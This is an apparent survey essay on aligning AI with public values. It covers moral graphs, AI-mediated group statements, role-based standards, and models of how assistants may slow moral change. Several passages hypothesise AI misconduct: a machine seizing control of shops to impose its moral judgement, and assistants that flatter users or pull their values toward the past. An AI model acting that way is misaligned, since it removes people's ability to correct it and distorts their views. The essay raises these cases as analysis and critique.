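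Suppose values A and B each have an arrow to C, and C has an arrow to D. More arrows point to C than to D, but with PageRank's usual settings D scores 41%, C 34%, and A and B about 12.5% each. D benefits from the support for C, even though nobody compared D with A or B. Ranking D highest is reasonable if anyone who thinks C wiser than A, and D wiser than C, would also think D wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues make this assumption but say it needs more research.

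The researchers tried the method on 500 people who matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of the participants finished within about 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% said its position was fair. On the abortion question, the value that women with experience of the decision put forward most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This suggests that the graph can make use of relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, but the evidence comes from only one value on one question.

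The stories are a weakness because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants heard only the case for the change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by showing some participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction.

The interview may also lose part of what people came to say. The paper compares the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with a value about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. A kind, secular grandmother would fit that description, but a believer wouldn't think she had a priest's authority. Participants who began with slogans were as likely as the others to say that their values expressed what they cared about, so many of them may not mind this loss. It also matters less for a chatbot,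 which has to talk to the girl, than for a legislature, which has to decide whether abortion should be legal.

A person can trace each result back to the cards and votes behind it, and later participants can add new ones. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that a majority decides what counts as an improvement. But participants don't control what happens to the graph. OpenAI supported the work through its Democratic Inputs programme, which funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme and found that its projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They called for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

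### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

The participants in the moral graph study never had to agree on a text. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that helps groups to do this. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

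1. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph with their opinion and reasons.
2. One language model read the paragraphs and wrote many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the statements, and a voting rule combined these predictions to choose the best ones.
4. The participants ranked the chosen statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
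5. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements. The group ranked these too, and then chose between the best revised statement and the original winner.

The voting rule in the third step prevents similar statements from splitting the vote. If six people out of ten wanted a compromise but divided evenly between two wordings of it, a rival statement with four votes would win a simple count.

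The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training who could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly. Professional mediators might have done better, but they would probably have taken longer than the system, which needs only seconds.

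Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of people on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, it rises by 40 points when one person joins the majority, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. Agreement did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than anything special about AI.

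People who began in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements weighted their opinions at 29%, and the revised statements weighted them at 36%. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often (in 29–32% of discussions) than towards the minority (20–26%).

The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts. However, they measured only which way each statement leaned, and a statement could take a middle position while giving one side the better arguments. The system also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may get an inaccurate statement.

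*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested a chat assistant that suggested messages during divisive online conversations, for users to accept, modify or ignore. The users' partners rated the conversations more highly, but policy views stayed the same. This result matters because some critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never meant deliberation to be designed around reaching consensus. The creators of the Habermas Machine reply that a group can endorse a statement that sets out its disagreement fairly.

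Participants in these groups also never spoke to one another. This may make people more honest, but it gives them little chance to build the trust they may need to carry out what they agreed. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post that accepts the study's findings, argues that AI should support human relationships. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups of people can be much less willing to accept AI mediation, and if those groups stay away, the result no longer represents the public.

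Larger groups bring other problems. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that statements written to please thousands of people could become bland, and that it is already hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody held. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements at every level. But a view held by one person at each table, or 100 people in all, never reaches the next round if every table's statement omits it.

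Participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to reduce this work by giving people AI representatives that deliberate for them. A representative could attend far more discussions than its owner. But the owner would miss the arguments, and might not know why they should accept a compromise the representative had accepted on their behalf.

### Standards for roles and institutions

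*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that each AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people with a stake in the system, rather than try to combine everyone's preferences. A mother might want a hiring system to choose her son, for example, but agree that hiring systems shouldn't favour anyone's relatives. Adding up preferences would count her wish for her son, while a negotiated standard would use only her view of fair hiring. An AI tutor and a hiring system could follow different standards, so society wouldn't have to agree on a single set of values for every machine.

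This makes agreement easier, but Baum and Slavkovik's questions still apply. Someone must decide who has a stake in the hiring system and what happens if the stakeholders can't agree. If the company is allowed to use the system without an agreement, it has little reason to compromise. Accepted standards for a role can also be unjust, as those for wives and servants once were. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that wives and servants would have had a say in the negotiation, but this is a good answer only if they could have refused the result.

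In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from machines to institutions. A machine that does exactly what its owner wants can still do harm if the owner's goals are bad for everyone else. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for investors, with more of what the user cared about lost at each step.

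As a remedy, they propose *thick models of value*, structured descriptions that distinguish values from cravings, fashions and slogans, and that can represent why people hold those values. The moral graph is their main example. They suggest using such models in personal assistants, in agents that must follow social norms, in negotiations between AI systems, in markets and in regulation.

In a market, an AI intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay an assistant's developer according to how much the users' lives improved, as judged by their own values. But the developer could then earn more by changing those values, just as Alice's assistant could satisfy her by making her care less about her health. Edelman and colleagues say the measure of improvement must resist manipulation, but leave open how to make it do so.

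In regulation, AI systems representing the public could use a record of its values to negotiate as fast as companies' AI systems do. Suppose a company's system seeks permits for a project that would displace thousands of people. The public's AI representatives could object immediately, and people could inspect their reasoning later. But if the representatives agreed to the project by mistake, people might not find out until after they had lost their homes.

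Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They compare these models to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences without dictating what anyone says. The comparison is a little generous, because a thick model might also limit which values people can express. Edelman and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might exclude "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means to other things. Most people would probably agree, but for anyone who disagreed, the model would leave out one of their values.

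### Should machines judge for themselves?

None of these methods guarantees a good result, because a whole society can be wrong. Sparks's essay *Machines and Moral Judgment*, published by AI Impacts, concludes that generally capable machines need to make moral judgements of their own, which takes more than following a moral theory or predicting what people would say. In Sparks's view, even when a machine has reason to believe people want something, it should be able to judge whether doing it would be good.

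Sparks develops this argument against the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that machines should learn and satisfy human preferences. Russell accepts that some people enjoy others' suffering, and expects the victims' preferences to count against theirs. But if 1,000 people would each gain one point from humiliating someone who would lose 500, the total still favours humiliation by 500 points. Sparks thinks such preferences should not count, even if everyone shares them.

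It isn't clear how to build a machine that can do this. An ordinary reinforcement learner can't evaluate whether its reward is worth pursuing. Russell's machines are uncertain about the reward only because they are uncertain about what people want, so enough observation could remove the uncertainty. Sparks wants a kind of doubt that would remain even if the machine knew what people want, and admits that nobody knows how to produce it.

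Sparks also accepts that the machine's judgements could be mistaken. Mistakes are much less dangerous if the machine can only argue for its judgements. A machine that told the town's shopkeepers that shunning the minority was wrong could help them change their minds, and they could still disagree. If it took control of the shops instead, it might be right about the minority, but the town would have no way to correct it when it was wrong about something else.

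Another reason to keep such decisions with people is that someone has to take responsibility for them, even if machines become better judges. A patient who doesn't get a kidney may want someone to answer for the decision, and a machine can't do that the way a doctor or an official can. But human oversight achieves little if the overseer can't follow the machine's reasoning and approves whatever it recommends.

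People could try to keep responsibility by writing the rules themselves and leaving machines to apply them. But the two jobs can be hard to separate, as in kidney allocation. If people choose the ten factors and their weights, a machine that ranks the patients is only applying the rules. But some patients will have circumstances that those people never considered, and if the machine makes exceptions for them, it is starting to write the rules. It could refer these cases to a committee instead, but the committee would have to decide quickly because a donated kidney doesn't keep for long.

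## When a society's values change together with its AI assistants

People can revise a rule like the kidney formula once enough of them see it as unfair. But if they discuss moral questions with AI assistants every day, the assistants may affect whether they see it that way. An assistant that serves someone's initial preferences can lock that person into them, and researchers have asked whether the same could happen to a whole society.

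### The argument from moral progress

Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argued in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* that machines built on current morality could slow moral progress. Companies have a commercial reason to build such machines, because people prefer ones whose moral decisions match their own. People also like to hand over hard choices. Even some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to settle medical dilemmas. As people hand over more of these choices to machines that follow today's norms, they hear less from the people trying to change those norms.

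English employment law shows how this can happen. Some of its rules date from when judges thought in terms of masters and servants. These rules suit modern workplaces badly, but they are hard to remove because later law relies on them.

To avoid assuming a complete moral theory, Kenward and Sinclair count a change in people's values as progress if it makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering much less likely without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Their main example is the environment, which many people say they care about more than their behaviour suggests. A machine that learned from that behaviour would learn the weaker concern, and people who followed its advice might feel they had done enough.

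Engineers could give machines more progressive values instead, but Kenward and Sinclair doubt that this would work. Nobody has authorised the engineers to choose those values. People also tend to resent do-gooders and distrust outsiders, and a machine that offers moral advice may seem to be both. They base this prediction on studies of how people treat each other. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that few machines were making moral decisions when they wrote, and they don't estimate the size of the risk.

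### A model of people and their assistants

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of a similar risk. A person's values are a point, V, in a space with many dimensions. Each person has their own assistant, whose picture of them is another point, M. A third point, E, marks the values that work best in the person's surroundings, and it moves as technology and the economy change. At each step, four things move the person's values:

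- they explore, which shifts V slightly at random;
- they move towards the average of the people they know;
- they get feedback from their surroundings, which moves them a fraction w of the way towards E;
- their assistant pulls them a fraction α of the way towards M.

The assistant then updates its picture:

M_t+1 = (1 − λ) · M_t + λ · V_t.

This is a running average of the person's past values that, as with exponential down-weighting, gives older values less and less weight. The assistant therefore pulls people towards what they used to value.

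Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust an assistant that closely follows its picture of them, and so to be more open to its influence. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That AI was arguing against what people believed, so the experiment shows that an assistant can change people's beliefs but not that it holds them to their old values.

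### How far people fall behind

Suppose E moves in one direction at a constant speed v, and leave out exploration and neighbours. After a while, the person and the assistant both move at speed v too, each a fixed distance behind. We can work out those distances in two steps:

1. The assistant covers a fraction λ of its distance from the person at each step. To keep up, it needs λ · gap = v, so the gap between them is v/λ.
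2. Feedback moves the person forward by w · lag, where the lag is their distance from E, and the assistant pulls them back by α · v/λ. To keep up, they need w · lag − α · v/λ = v.

Solving for the lag gives

lag = (α + λ)v / (λw).

With the paper's usual settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the results are:

| Assistant's pull, α | Person's lag behind E | Gap between person and assistant |
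|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The gap in the last column doesn't depend on α. A person whose assistant pulls hard is six times as far behind as they would be without the pull, but the assistant's picture of them is just as accurate, so they can't tell from the gap that they are further behind. In the model, the chance that someone uses their assistant depends only on this gap, and a gap of 0.02 makes that chance 99.8%.

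Faster updating reduces the lag that the assistant adds, which is αv/(λw). If α is 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the total lag from 0.24 to 0.08. However, Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth. An assistant that updates fast would also adjust to preferences its user has only on a bad day.

The lag grows if people learn about the world through the assistant. In an extension of the model, the assistant replaces part of what they see with its own outdated picture. If it replaces half, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

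The formula applies only to norms that keep moving in the same direction. If E wandered at random in steps of the same size, many of the steps would cancel out, and the same equations would give a typical lag of only about 0.006 without the assistant's pull and 0.015 at α = 0.5. The pull would still increase the lag, but by much less than when norms move steadily.

### Shocks, flattery and friends

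Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 pairs of people and assistants with 60 dimensions of value, 40 of them common to everyone and 20 specific to a local group. When they suddenly moved E by 0.8, people whose assistants had a stronger pull took longer to recover. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After a larger shock of 1.5, people with α at 0.1 soon adapted, but those with α at 0.5 kept using their assistants throughout and were still far from the new E when the run ended.

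The paper describes this second group as trapped, but it also proves that the effects of any shock die away in the basic model, so lock-in in this model is a long delay rather than a permanent state. If we again leave out exploration and neighbours, the distance to the new E halves after about 14 steps with no pull, 25 steps at α = 0.1 and 80 steps at α = 0.5. The run lasted only 150 steps and the shock came at step 30, which left 120 steps for recovery.

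In the model, flattery hides part of the gap between person and assistant. This makes little difference when the gap is 0.02, because hardly anyone stops using the assistant even without flattery. If λ were 0.01, the gap would be 0.2 and use would fall to 82%, but flattery that hid 90% of the squared gap would bring it back to 98%. Flattery therefore leads people to delegate more tasks to an assistant with an outdated picture of them. It doesn't increase the lag in their own values, because the basic equations apply the same pull whether or not people use their assistants. Flattery probably would increase the lag in a model where people who stopped using an assistant escaped its pull.

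Social ties don't change the population's average lag if everyone faces the same surroundings, since friends move towards each other by equal amounts. Ties can still help by averaging out people's random exploration. But they cause problems when groups need different values. If the best values are +1 for one group and −1 for another, and ties between the groups pull as strongly as feedback does, the groups settle at +1/3 and −1/3 instead.

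Assistants that follow only their own users don't affect where the groups settle, but developers also give assistants values of their own. If these values are at 0 and pull people as strongly as feedback does, the groups settle at +1/2 and −1/2 even if they never meet.

### When the surroundings are wrong

All of these results treat distance from E as a loss. In Britain in the 1780s, the slave trade was legal and profitable, and people who spoke against it could lose friends and business, so E lay close to acceptance of the trade. The model would score an abolitionist as badly adapted and a slave trader as well adapted. But the abolitionist was right, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Kenward and Sinclair describe moral progress as the work of people like the abolitionist, who persuade a majority to adopt a minority view.

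If the abolitionist has an assistant that has learned their values, feedback draws them towards accepting the trade while the assistant draws them back to their earlier convictions. The arithmetic is the same as after a shock, so half of their opposition disappears after 14 steps without the assistant's pull, but only after 80 steps at α = 0.5. The delay seemed harmful before, but here it protects them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a strong pull could protect people against harmful shifts, such as the erosion of human rights, and that their model can't distinguish harmful shifts from good ones.

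This matters for the proposed remedy, *adaptive alignment*, which weakens the assistant's pull when someone is far from E and restores it once they have caught up. A further version also makes the assistant update faster during that period. In simulations, this helps people adapt after a shock. But it would also withdraw the assistant's support from the abolitionist for disagreeing with everyone else, and once the abolitionist gave in, it would quickly record the change as their new values. A designer would also need some way to measure E.

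The basic model leaves out what abolitionists were trying to do, which was to change their surroundings. In one extension, E moves a fraction κ of the way towards the population's average values at each step, while an outside force pushes it forward at speed v. Its eventual speed is

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

If κ and w are both 0.05 and λ is 0.1, norms move at half of v with no pull from assistants (α = 0), a third of v at α = 0.1, and a seventh of v at α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this slowdown "double stagnation" because people hold back their institutions as well as themselves.

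But in this model all progress comes from outside, and people can only slow it. Suppose there is no outside force, and the public's values and their assistants' pictures of them start at 1 while institutions start at 0. Under the same equations, the public and its institutions meet at 0.5 with no pull from the assistants, but at about 0.86 when α is 0.5. In this case, assistants that hold people to their values would help a public that is ahead of its institutions.

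Some conclusions pass this test. An assistant that pulls people towards their past slows change in any direction, people can't detect this from its accuracy, and faster updating reduces the slowing. The claim that a weaker pull is always better fails the test, because it assumes the change is good.

### Later centuries as the standard

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, used history as a standard instead. They trained language models of two sizes on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models to stand in for people of those centuries. An assistant learns from the feedback of each century's model in turn, and the researchers compare the assistant's values with the models' on 19 scales, using answers to about 5,000 questions.

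The first of three tests measures how well the assistant keeps up with the values of the current century, and the second measures how close it comes to those of later centuries. In the third, the historical models also learn from the assistant's answers, and the researchers check whether the models' values still develop as they did in history.

The paper compared assistants retrained on each century's feedback with assistants that extrapolated from earlier trends. The results were mixed. When both used a separate reward model, the best extrapolating assistant scored 29.5 for closeness to later centuries and the best retrained one scored 23.3. With direct preference optimisation, retraining scored slightly higher, at 31.7 to 31.3. In the third test, also with direct preference optimisation, extrapolation led by 39.0 to 36.7. The paper calls these results exploratory. Its historical models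 reflected past changes in values only weakly, and almost all of the text was in English.

This standard handles the abolitionist better, because an 18th-century assistant that opposed slavery would match the values of later centuries. But later values are not always better. A 16th-century assistant could score higher by anticipating the attitudes of the 17th century, when European colonists were greatly expanding slavery.

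### One assistant for everyone

Tomašev and colleagues give each person a separate assistant, but in practice many people use the same few language models, which companies train on feedback from large numbers of users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who share one assistant and are all trying to estimate the same quantity. In each round, people receive new evidence and tell the assistant their current estimates. The assistant combines these and reports the result, which people treat as independent evidence. But the combined estimate already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence twice, then again in later rounds.

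Let N − 1 be the number of people, a the assistant's trust in each person, and b each person's trust in the assistant, where 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1) · a · b > 1.

Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by the number of people times the two trust levels. With 100 people and both trust levels at 0.09, this product is 0.81, so old evidence fades and the group finds the truth. If both trust levels are 0.11, the product is 1.21, so early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer.

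Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a popular chatbot's many users may not make this condition easy to meet. If the assistant averaged its users' views, a would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require b to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the assistant more than they trusted themselves.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each held an opinion from a Reddit debate, for example on whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy summarised all the opinions and presented the summary as an expert view. After 200 rounds, opinions had gathered near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the copies received no new evidence, and their instructions specified how much to trust the expert, so people who read the news and argue with friends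 may not converge like this.

### Looking for lock-in in real conversations

The same researchers looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these concepts were. If new versions of a model feed users' ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster when a new version is released.

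On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three version changes Qiu and colleagues could study. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 conversations and rose among GPT-3.5 ones. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

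The measure also records what people talk about, not what they think about it. Two users on opposite sides of the abortion debate mention many of the same concepts, so the variety of concepts could fall while disagreement stayed the same.

Another possible explanation is that the mix of users changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. The user population changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. They also found that WildChat contains far too many highly practised users to represent the public. Their study measured habits, such as the kinds of task people brought, so it doesn't show that individuals' values stayed the same. But it is a reason to give more weight to the analysis of individual users, where the evidence for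 lock-in is weaker.

A shared assistant may not make everyone alike. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while networks that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists conditions that should affect the outcome, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how much those answers are personalised, and how often people act on the advice. Personalisation makes people less likely to converge on one view, but it also gives each assistant the detailed record of the past that causes the lag in Tomašev and colleagues' model.

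Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that randomly alters the answers some people get from a chatbot, so researchers could compare those people with everyone else. This would measure the chatbot's influence on people. To test the whole loop, the experiment would also have to last long enough for a company to retrain the chatbot on what those people went on to say.
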